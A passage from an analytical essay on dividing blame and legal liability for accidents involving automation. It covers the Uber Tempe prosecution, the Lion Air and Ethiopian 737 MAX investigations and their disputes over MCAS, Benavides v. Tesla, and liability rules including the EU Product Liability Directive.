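Prosecutors cleared the company before they charged the operator. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Polk also wrote that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

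Polk then returned the case to Maricopa County because, with Uber no longer involved, the conflict of interest was gone. On 27 August 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty the following month (Insurance Journal, 2020). The county attorney, Allister Adel, described the case as distracted driving, according to KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. That description treats the operator of an experimental vehicle much like any driver with a phone. In *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyer Morrison argued that prosecutors had not presented the evidence to the grand jury fairly.

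On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty under a plea agreement to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

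| | Operator | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision on charges** | Charged with negligent homicide in August 2020 | Cleared of criminal liability in March 2019 |
| **Outcome** | Guilty plea to endangerment and three years' probation | Private settlement with the family |
| **NTSB's later or earlier finding** | Probable cause, nine months before the charge | Contributing factors, eight months after the decision |

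Uber settled with Herzberg's family about two weeks after the crash, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018.

The NTSB's ranking cannot explain why Uber was not prosecuted, because Polk's decision came first. A likelier explanation is that prosecutors look for a person whose conduct was bad enough to punish. Vasquez's conduct was on video, while Uber's part in the crash was many decisions about radar frequencies, false alarms, staffing and supervision, probably made by different people, several of whom could give a sensible reason for their own choice. Without Polk's reasons, nobody outside the office can tell whether this is why Uber was not charged or whether prosecutors thought it had done nothing criminal.

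The result still looks like the pattern Elish describes. Vasquez, the operator, got a criminal record, while Uber, which had designed her job, paid an undisclosed settlement. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no court had to weigh her inattention against the software's failure. A Florida jury did divide fault between a driver and Tesla in 2025.

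## When inquiries disagree: the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

A single agency investigated the Tempe crash and decided how to state its cause. Air accidents often involve several countries, whose investigators may read the same evidence differently. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after taking off from Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both a false sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down until the pilots lost control.

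Indonesia and Ethiopia each led the inquiry into their own crash, and the NTSB took part in both. The Indonesian investigators found causes at several organizations and refused to rank them. The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause, and the NTSB and its French counterpart publicly objected.

### How one sensor could keep triggering MCAS

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they would probably change how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training. MCAS met both needs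 by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains the system in detail.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. MCAS ran on one computer at a time and used only that computer's sensor. It switched computers from flight to flight, starting with the left one after each power-up. Lion Air 610 was the aircraft's first flight of the day, so MCAS was running on the left computer, and the left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high.

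MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. Once the Lion Air crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS reacted to the false reading by moving the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt MCAS and move the stabilizer back with their electric trim switches, but using the switches also reset MCAS. Five seconds after the pilots released them, MCAS read the same faulty sensor and moved the stabilizer again.

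A pilot who undid only part of the movement therefore ended each cycle further out of trim. If MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot put back 1.5, the aircraft would be 4 degrees out of trim after four cycles, close to the stabilizer's limit of 4.2. A very short press of the trim switch could be worse than none, because it reset MCAS, which would otherwise have stopped after one activation. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the system to disable that safeguard whenever MCAS was operating. The pilots could stop MCAS completely with a pair of cutout switches, but these disconnected the electric trim, so the pilots then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

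When Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS activating by mistake, it followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and then trim the aircraft properly. It therefore classified the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That classification did not require the more detailed analyses that, in KNKT's view, could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. Boeing's simulator tests of the failure covered a stabilizer movement of only 0.6 degrees, the original design limit, which Boeing later raised to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The tests also left out the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots did discuss repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to correct each one.

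The classification also set the acceptable failure rate, which was once in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure and once in 10 million for a "hazardous" one. KNKT estimated that sensors on the MAX failed about once in a million hours, which would meet the first limit but not the second. However, it based this estimate on one failure in a young fleet. Boeing counted 25 stall-warning activations, mostly from sensor failures, in 240 million flight hours across all 737s, or about one in 10 million hours, which is close to the stricter limit. The stronger criticism of Boeing is that it based the classification on an assumption about pilots' behavior that it had not tested under realistic conditions.

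### Nine contributing factors, unranked

KNKT found nine contributing factors in the loss of Lion Air 610. It used ICAO's definition of the term, which is looser than the but-for test. Its list mostly describes faults without naming who was responsible for them, so the right-hand column below draws on the rest of its report.

| | Contributing factor | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions followed industry guidelines but proved wrong | Boeing, and the FAA, which had published the guidance |
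| **2** | Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of cockpit effects, reliance on one sensor seemed acceptable and met certification requirements | Boeing and the FAA |
| **3** | MCAS relied on a single sensor | Boeing |
| **4** | Flight manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS | Boeing, with the FAA's agreement |
| **5** | The alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work | Boeing and its software subcontractor; the FAA also missed the error |
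| **6** | The replacement sensor came out of an earlier repair miscalibrated | Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida |
| **7** | Investigators could not establish that anyone had tested the sensor properly after installing it | Batam Aero Technic, Lion Air's maintenance contractor |
| **8** | The aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stall warning on the previous flight or the procedure that had stopped MCAS | The previous Lion Air crew |
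| **9** | The pilots did not effectively manage the alerts, the MCAS activations and the radio calls | The accident crew, and Lion Air, whose training had revealed the same weaknesses without curing them |

KNKT stated that its list is chronological and that the order does not show how much each factor contributed. The order still affects how the list reads. The NTSB's statement on Tempe began with the person closest to the collision, whereas in KNKT's list the accident crew comes last, after decisions that Boeing and the FAA had made years earlier.

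Counting the entries that name each company would be as arbitrary as the Shapley shares were for the Patriot shootdown. Boeing appears in five and Xtra in one, but the first three entries describe parts of the same design decision.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Nurcahyo Utomo, a KNKT investigator, told a news conference that the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent. This claim is much stronger than the definition in KNKT's report, because it makes every factor a but-for cause. The evidence supports it better for some factors than for others.

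There is strong evidence that the sensor contributed to the crash. Xtra had calibrated it in 2017 with a device that could introduce an error if someone left a switch in the wrong position, and could then hide that error in the final test. Xtra had no written instructions for the device, but the FAA had accepted it anyway. A mechanic in Denpasar, on Bali, fitted the sensor the day before the crash. If the sensor had been calibrated correctly, the left computer would not have received the false reading it acted on.

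The installation test is harder to judge. The mechanic said the result was satisfactory but did not record the values, and the photographs he gave investigators showed a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing ran the same test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, the sensor failed, so a proper test should have caught the error. KNKT had good grounds for suspicion but wrote only that it could not determine that the test was done properly, so nobody has established factor 7 as a but-for cause.

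The effect of the previous crew's omission is uncertain in a different way. They flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS activated 12 times before they used the cutout switches, after 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The captain then reported the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure light, but not the stall warning or the use of the switches. A fuller log entry might have led the mechanics in Jakarta to ground the aircraft. It is less certain that it would have helped the next crew directly, because their cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the problems already in the log.

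On the accident flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer pressed the trim switches too briefly, and the force needed to hold the nose up rose to 103 pounds, above the certification limit of 75. The first officer's training records showed earlier trouble with aircraft handling. The two pilots had also struggled to find and complete a checklist while an air traffic controller gave them eight heading changes. They had reported a flight control problem but not declared an emergency.

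Before KNKT published its report, Lion Air and Indonesian regulators complained that they were getting too much of the blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the report came out. Xtra replied that the revocation was a separate matter and did not show that Xtra was responsible for the accident. KNKT kept its findings and put Lion Air's comments in their own appendix.

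### Three accounts of Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing in a bulletin and the FAA in an emergency directive told pilots to use the cutout switches if a false sensor reading made the stabilizer push the nose down. Ethiopian Airlines had passed this information to its pilots four months before its own crash.

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces long extracts from the final report that Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau released in December 2022. The left sensor began sending false values about ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off, and the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after 33 seconds. MCAS then moved the stabilizer by 2.5 units (2.5 degrees), and the captain trimmed back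 for only two seconds.

When MCAS activated again, the captain trimmed for nine seconds, and the first officer switched off the electric trim. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the speed passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. More than two minutes later, the pilots apparently switched the electric trim back on and used it twice, for a second each time. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft hit the ground 18 seconds after that activation ended.

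The NTSB and the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, had assisted the inquiry. They accepted that MCAS played a central role but wanted other causes added.

| | Ethiopia's bureau | NTSB | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probable cause** | Repeated MCAS inputs after a false sensor reading, and MCAS's "unrecoverable activation system" | The MCAS inputs, and the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust | The crew's actions and poor teamwork also played a role, especially before MCAS first activated |
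| **Contributing factors** | The single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the missing sensor alert, and poor training and guidance from Boeing | Add the airline's failure to prepare its crews, and the impact that damaged the sensor | Add missed procedures after take-off, the attempts to engage the autopilot, too little electric trim, no reduction in thrust, and the airline's way of informing pilots |
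| **Why the sensor failed** | An electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production | An object hit it, most likely a bird | An object hit it, most likely a bird |

The BEA was more critical of the crew than the NTSB and focused on an earlier part of the flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that much of the BEA's analysis covers only 75 seconds, beginning with the stall warning. The BEA argued that the crew should have disconnected the automatic throttle in those seconds, which would have made the aircraft easier to control later. It also criticized Ethiopian Airlines for sending the MCAS warning through an electronic document system that could not show whether pilots had read or understood it.

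### What the investigators disputed as fact

Some of these disagreements concern what happened, and better evidence could in principle resolve them. The clearest example is the disagreement about the sensor. Ethiopia's bureau concluded that a wiring defect had probably cut the power to the sensor's heater. It pointed out that the four-month-old aircraft had had intermittent electrical and flight control faults since its first weeks in service. It also found no dead bird near the flight path.

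The NTSB answered with an analysis by Collins Aerospace, which had made the sensor. Collins found that the recorded values closely matched earlier cases in which a bird had partly broken off a sensor's vane, and did not fit any internal failure. The NTSB added that investigators had searched the runway area eight days after the crash but had not searched the ground beneath the point where the readings went wrong. *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings* reports that nobody recovered the sensor.

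A bird strike is the better explanation, though it remains unproven. The Ethiopian bureau weakened its theory further by extending it to Lion Air 610. It argued that a miscalibrated sensor could not explain the faults on that aircraft in the days before the crash, but KNKT had already explained them. The original sensor became unreliable in the cold, so a mechanic replaced it, and the miscalibrated replacement then caused different problems.

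Another dispute concerns two cockpit messages that warn when the captain's and first officer's instruments show different speeds or altitudes. The NTSB complained that a draft of the Ethiopian report wrongly said the messages had not appeared. The flight recorder did not log them, but calculations and tests in Boeing's simulator indicated that they had appeared. The pilots never mentioned them, and the BEA thought the pilots had most probably not seen them. Ethiopia's final report came closer to this view, allowing that the messages could have appeared while the pilots were looking at another warning light. If they did, the remaining disagreement is mainly about why the pilots missed them.

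The agencies also disagreed about whether Boeing had answered questions from Ethiopian Airlines after the Lion Air crash. The bureau wrote that Boeing had declined to clarify its guidance. The NTSB cited a reply dated 3 December 2018, in which Boeing told the airline to use the cutout switches if the stabilizer moved by itself. Both could be partly right, since Boeing may have replied without resolving what the airline was asking.

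The BEA and Ethiopia's bureau drew different conclusions from the captain's attempts to engage the autopilot. The BEA listed his "insistence" as a contributing factor because the stall warning procedure includes disconnecting the autopilot. Ethiopia's bureau agreed that he had departed from the procedure, but suggested that he may have thought the autopilot would end the failure, because Boeing's bulletin described it as occurring "during manual flight only". This explanation is reasonable, since MCAS did work only with the autopilot off, but it cannot be confirmed because nothing on the voice recording shows what he was thinking.

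### Whose interests were at stake

Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines. The country's transport minister presented the findings and said they confirmed that nothing had been wrong before take-off, according to the state news agency ENA (2022). That is hard to reconcile with the bureau's own account of months of electrical trouble. The bureau's statement of causes did not name the crew, the airline or the airport, and Aviation Week observed that the airline's training and safety programmes had received little scrutiny.

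The NTSB represented the United States, where Boeing designs and builds its aircraft and where the FAA certified the MAX. Its proposed additions would have moved some attention from Boeing to the crew, the airline and a bird strike. But the NTSB is independent of both Boeing and the FAA, and in 2019 it had sent the FAA seven recommendations arising from the two crashes. NTSB (2023) also repeated that it agreed with the overall finding on MCAS. The NTSB is more credible because, like the RAF board that found fault with its own Tornado, it accepted a conclusion that was unwelcome in its own country. The Ethiopian bureau admitted in its analysis that the crew had departed from procedures, but did not list this as a cause.

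France had commercial ties to both Boeing and its main rival. Airbus has its headquarters there, and the French company Safran helps make the MAX's engines, so the BEA had no obvious reason to protect Boeing. Its agreement with the NTSB is still weaker support than it seems, because both agencies relied on some of the same evidence, namely Collins's analysis of the sensor and tests in Boeing's simulator.

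John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Delta and Airbus, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that lawyers suing Boeing must be happy with the Ethiopian report, but that it missed important safety lessons. He was right about the lessons. If an airline sends its pilots an urgent warning and cannot tell whether they have understood it, other airlines need to know, however badly Boeing designed MCAS.

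### Could the crew have recovered?

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau called the activation of MCAS "unrecoverable". The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. Whether recovery was possible depends on which moment of the flight and which pilots one considers.

Good evidence indicates that recovery was possible at first. The captain's nine-second trim input completely offset the second MCAS activation, and a similar input after the first activation would have brought the aircraft much closer to normal. The pilots who later tried to repeat the flight in Boeing's simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming until the force on the column eased. Reducing thrust would also have helped. The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew with the same kind of failure regained control and landed safely.

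However, the simulator pilots knew what they were there to study. Three airline crews are known to have faced the failure without that advantage, and only one survived. Its pilots took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, had a third pilot in the cockpit, and had heard beforehand about the aircraft's sensor trouble. Three crews are too few to calculate a success rate, but none of them behaved as Boeing had assumed pilots would in its safety assessment. KNKT found that both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, roughly as Boeing had expected. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would then trim consistently, but these crews did not.

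The Ethiopian crew also had misleading information. The shaking column and the coloured bands on the captain's speed display indicated that the aircraft was flying dangerously slowly, while the number on the same display kept rising. The automatic throttle malfunctioned because of the bad sensor, but it gave no warning and left the engines at take-off thrust. The first officer had only about 300 flying hours, and the BEA thought events had overwhelmed him from the moment the stall warning began.

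The crew's use of the cutout switches is the strongest point in their favour. They found the switches much sooner than the surviving Lion Air crew had, probably because of the warnings issued after the Lion Air crash. According to a note in Boeing's bulletin, pilots could first use the electric trim to ease the load. But Ethiopia's bureau argued that this did not match the checklist or the crew's training, in which pilots cut off the electric trim immediately and then trimmed by hand.

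Once they had done so, the aircraft was about 2.7 units out of trim. Each unit takes 15 turns of the wheel, so the pilots needed about 40 turns while at least one of them pulled on the column with around 100 pounds of force. In simulator tests at 220 and 340 knots, investigators found even a single turn extremely difficult. Pilots can make the wheel easier to turn by relaxing their pull and letting the nose drop, but shortly before this crew tried the wheel, the aircraft had been only about 1,900 feet above the ground. In another simulator test, an attempt to land with the trim in that position failed.

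"Unrecoverable" is therefore too strong for the flight as a whole, but close to the truth for the part after the crew switched off the electric trim. The NTSB was probably right that better use of trim and thrust would have saved the aircraft, but that is weak evidence that an ordinary crew would have managed it. The NTSB largely conceded this in 2019, when it recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses.

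If better handling would probably have prevented the crash, the crew's actions pass the but-for test and meet ICAO's definition of a contributing factor, so Ethiopia's bureau had no good reason to leave them out. Whether they belong beside MCAS in the probable cause is a matter of convention, and the Tempe case shows how loosely the NTSB applies its own convention. KNKT provided a better model in its ninth factor by naming the pilots' performance and attributing it partly to the difficulty of the situation.

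### How to record a disagreement

Annex 13 gives the other states taking part in an investigation 60 days to comment on a draft report. Flightradar24 explains that the lead investigators must then revise the report to reflect the comments or, if the commenting state wishes, append them. Ethiopia's bureau did neither in full. The electronic version of its report linked to an outdated set of NTSB comments and to a BEA document that lacked the comments the BEA had asked it to append.

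Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* describes how French investigators argued their case over successive drafts. They divided the flight into five phases and analysed the crew's performance in each, but the next draft covered their performance in only the last two. After the final report came out, the NTSB (2022) took the "unusual step" of publishing its own comments. A month later it published more, complaining that the report contained new material the agency had never had a chance to review. Someone who read only the official report would not have known how much of it was in dispute.

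Investigators could avoid this by first agreeing on a list of shared findings. For Ethiopian 302, the list would be long. All three agencies accepted that the left sensor gave false values, that these triggered MCAS repeatedly, that the captain's first trim input was too short, and that the engines stayed at take-off thrust. The lead agency should then print the latest version of each dissent in full, next to the finding it disputes, with a reply. For every remaining factual dispute, the agencies should say what evidence would change their minds.

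| Dispute over Ethiopian 302 | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| **What damaged the sensor** | The missing vane, or an independent laboratory test that cuts the heater power to an intact sensor and compares its output with the recorded values |
| **Whether the speed and altitude messages appeared** | A rerun of the display software with the recorded flight data by someone other than Boeing |
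| **Whether Boeing answered the airline** | The airline's questions and Boeing's reply of 3 December 2018, published in full |
| **Whether an ordinary crew could have recovered** | Simulator trials with airline pilots who have read the bulletin but do not know which failure is coming |

The last of these would replace a yes-or-no argument with a recovery rate. The NTSB's wording would look fair if nine in ten crews recovered, but the Ethiopian bureau's emphasis on the design would look much stronger if only three in ten did.

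Each agency would have to state its rule for choosing which causes to include in the headline finding, because no experiment can show which ones belong there. The rule could be to name every fault that passes the but-for test, or only those that some organization could have corrected before the flight. The Ethiopian bureau and the NTSB could then have argued about the rule directly instead of accusing each other of misreading the crash.

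## Dividing legal liability among the parties

A court hearing an injury claim must decide how much money is owed and who owes it, whereas the aviation agencies could simply publish their disagreement over Ethiopian 302. Once the injured person has proved that several parties caused the harm, a judge or jury usually assigns each party a share of the responsibility. If one party cannot pay its share, who bears the shortfall depends on where the case is heard.

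### Who covers a missing share

Suppose the patient in the invented hospital case has lost $10 million. A jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the model's developer, 30 per cent to the hospital and 20 per cent to the viewing software's maker, which is bankrupt and uninsured.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the patient cannot recover the bankrupt company's $2 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the whole $10 million from either solvent party. The party that pays can then seek contribution, meaning the other parties' shares, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth nothing. Some places therefore divide the missing share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. With the developer 50% at fault and the hospital 30%, the developer bears 50/80 of the whole loss and the hospital 30/80.

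| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Patient's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several liability** | $5m | $3m | $2m |
| **Joint and several; patient collects from the developer** | $7m | $3m | None |
| **Joint and several; patient collects from the hospital** | $5m | $5m | None |
| **Joint and several; missing share divided** | $6.25m | $3.75m | None |
| **Joint and several only above 50 per cent** | $5m | $3m | $2m |
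| **Joint and several only at 50 per cent or above** | $7m | $3m | None |

Many American states have adopted compromises like those in the last two rows. Texas generally makes a party liable for the full damages only if its share of the fault is above 50 per cent. Iowa does so at 50 per cent or more, but only for economic losses such as medical bills. In this example the difference is worth up to $2 million, and no jury can measure fault finely enough to tell 50 per cent from 51.

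The argument for joint and several liability is that someone has to bear the shortfall, and each defendant helped cause the whole injury while the patient did nothing wrong. *Walt Disney World v. Wood*, a Florida lawsuit from the 1980s, illustrates the argument against it. A woman was hurt on a miniature racetrack when her fiancé drove into her car. The jury put 85 per cent of the fault on him, 14 per cent on her and 1 per cent on Disney, but Disney had to pay 86 per cent of the damages. Florida's legislature later abolished the rule for most cases.

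Comparative fault reduces an injured person's award by their own share of the fault, so the woman lost 14 per cent of hers. Many American states bar the claim once that share reaches or passes 50 per cent. A few, including Alabama and Virginia, still bar most negligence claims by anyone who was at fault at all.

A defendant can also admit to being a but-for cause but argue that someone else's later act should end its responsibility. Courts call such an act a superseding cause and usually ask whether it was foreseeable. Under the second *Restatement of Torts*, a later act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act made the defendant's conduct negligent. The viewing company could hardly blame the tired doctor for trusting the screen, because doctors' trust in the screen is the reason to display the confidence figure.

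### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla made a similar argument in the first major Autopilot death case it lost before a jury. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, reached for it and drove through a stop sign into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

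The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Beth Bloom, a federal trial judge in southern Florida, sets out the undisputed facts. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning and never started emergency braking. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on on that road.

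McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He knew that stopping at signs was his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. One of their experts, the robotics professor Mary Cummings, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have been holding his phone without Autopilot. Another, Alan Moore, accepted that McGee could have crashed the same way in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had also run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent and confused about what the car could do. That is plausible, but the crash data could not establish his state of mind.

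They had better evidence that Tesla could have foreseen McGee's behaviour. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locks an inattentive driver out of Autopilot. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the final trip. Tesla recorded all this and did not significantly restrict his use of the system. With those records, Tesla would struggle to describe his distraction as an unforeseeable later event.

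Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. According to Fortune (2025), she let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages because a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life". *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, lists the three features the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

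Tesla answered that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The Chamber adds that braking for objects outside the lane would have produced more false alarms, which was also Uber's reason for holding back automatic braking in Tempe. This objection is fair for the braking feature but much weaker for the other two, because neither would make a car brake unnecessarily.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, who had already settled with the family and was not a defendant. The verdict does not show which missing feature or warning persuaded the jurors, so an engineer could learn much less from it than from an NTSB report.

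### The dispute over the crash data

The two sides also fought over what Tesla had done with the car's data. Cummings said in a Bloomberg podcast after the verdict that Tesla had deleted the file and tried to withhold the data, and that a forensic specialist had recovered it. The recovered data showed what the car had detected. She thought Tesla's conduct "bordered on criminal" and believed the jury had awarded punitive damages because of it.

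Tesla (2025) attached a transcript of that interview to its motion for a new trial, as evidence that the issue had prejudiced the jury. According to the motion, Bloom had already rejected the claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found no prejudice to the plaintiffs. She later ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects.

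Both accounts come from interested parties, since Cummings was the plaintiffs' paid expert. Tesla's objection about punitive damages is reasonable if its summary of the rulings is accurate, because what a company does with data after a crash cannot have caused the crash. Still, the plaintiffs needed a specialist to recover evidence from Tesla's own product, and most people injured by an automated system could not afford one.

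### The award and the appeal

The jury put the total loss at $129 million: $70 million for Angulo, and $35 million and $24 million for two of Benavides's relatives. Tesla owed 33 per cent of that, or $42.57 million. Florida no longer applies joint and several liability in such cases, so Tesla did not owe McGee's $86.43 million share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone must pay.

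Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded". The plaintiffs could apply this to the full $129 million, giving a cap of $387 million, which is more than the punitive award. Tesla applies it to the reduced $42.57 million. It argues that otherwise a company with 1 per cent of the fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of compensatory damages it owes.

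| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judgment as it stands** | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| **Cap based on the reduced figure** | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| **Punitive award equal to compensatory** | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| **No punitive damages** | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |

Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Refusing the offer would have left Tesla better off only in the last row of the table.

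In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times the net compensatory damages (Electrek quotes their brief). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

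Tesla's best chance is probably on punitive damages. A Florida appeals court ruled them out in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot death case, and federal judges applying Florida law normally follow such rulings unless the facts differ. Tesla argues that the records in the two cases are materially identical.

### Component makers, integrators and users

Tesla had designed both the car and Autopilot, so the jury did not have to divide the manufacturer's share. When several companies supply the parts, American product law generally holds a component maker liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product that became dangerous as a result. The integrator, which sells the finished product, is liable for all of it, including parts it bought from others. Either can be liable without having been careless if the product left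 the factory with a manufacturing fault. For a bad design, most courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed. A user is liable only for carelessness, judged against what a competent person in that position would have done. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness.

These categories fit the hospital case badly. The developer can argue that every model misses some tumours, so one miss does not prove a defect. The company that made the viewing software can argue that it displayed exactly what it received. The hospital connected the two products but sold neither, so it is liable only if it was careless. The most dangerous fault was in how the products worked together, and there may be no company that counts as the integrator responsible for that.

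Courts can partly close this gap through the duty to warn. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a case about asbestos on Navy ships, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers from a part that its product requires, if it has reason to know of the danger and no reason to think users will realize it. The decision covers only maritime law, but its reasoning would fit a viewer that is useless without a model. American courts also disagree about whether software is a "product". A federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI in 2025, but other courts have treated software as a service, which usually means an injured person has to prove negligence.

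### How contracts move the cost

The parties may have divided the cost by contract before the accident. AI vendors commonly limit what they owe a business customer, often to the previous twelve months' fees. Some also require an indemnity, under which the customer reimburses the vendor for claims that arise from how the customer uses the product.

Such terms can matter more than the jury's percentages. If the patient collects the whole $10 million from the hospital, the hospital would normally recover $5 million from the developer. But if their contract caps such claims at $200,000, the hospital recovers only that and bears $9.8 million of the loss. The cap does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract, so under several liability the developer would still have to pay the patient $5 million. A broad indemnity could shift that $5 million to the hospital, which would then pay $8 million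 in all. However, courts often refuse to enforce an indemnity for the developer's own negligence unless the contract plainly covers it.

Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend many of their business customers against copyright claims over AI output. Those promises don't cover a patient's lawsuit against a hospital over a missed tumour.

Vendors can reasonably argue for limiting their liability. A company that sells a general model for a small fee cannot foresee every use of it, while the hospital chooses the task, the staff and the checks. But the hospital cannot inspect or retrain the model. If a contract moves the whole loss to the hospital, the vendor has less reason to fix the model, even though it is best able to do so.

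### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon limit how such contracts can affect an injured person. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) is due to cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Member states have until the same date to write the new rules into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

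The directive defines software as a product, a point disputed in American law, and includes AI systems and software supplied over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer also stays liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the finished product and from the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer integrated or allowed someone to integrate. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative are liable too. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer. Liability is joint and several, and the companies cannot exclude or limit their liability to the injured person by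 contract.

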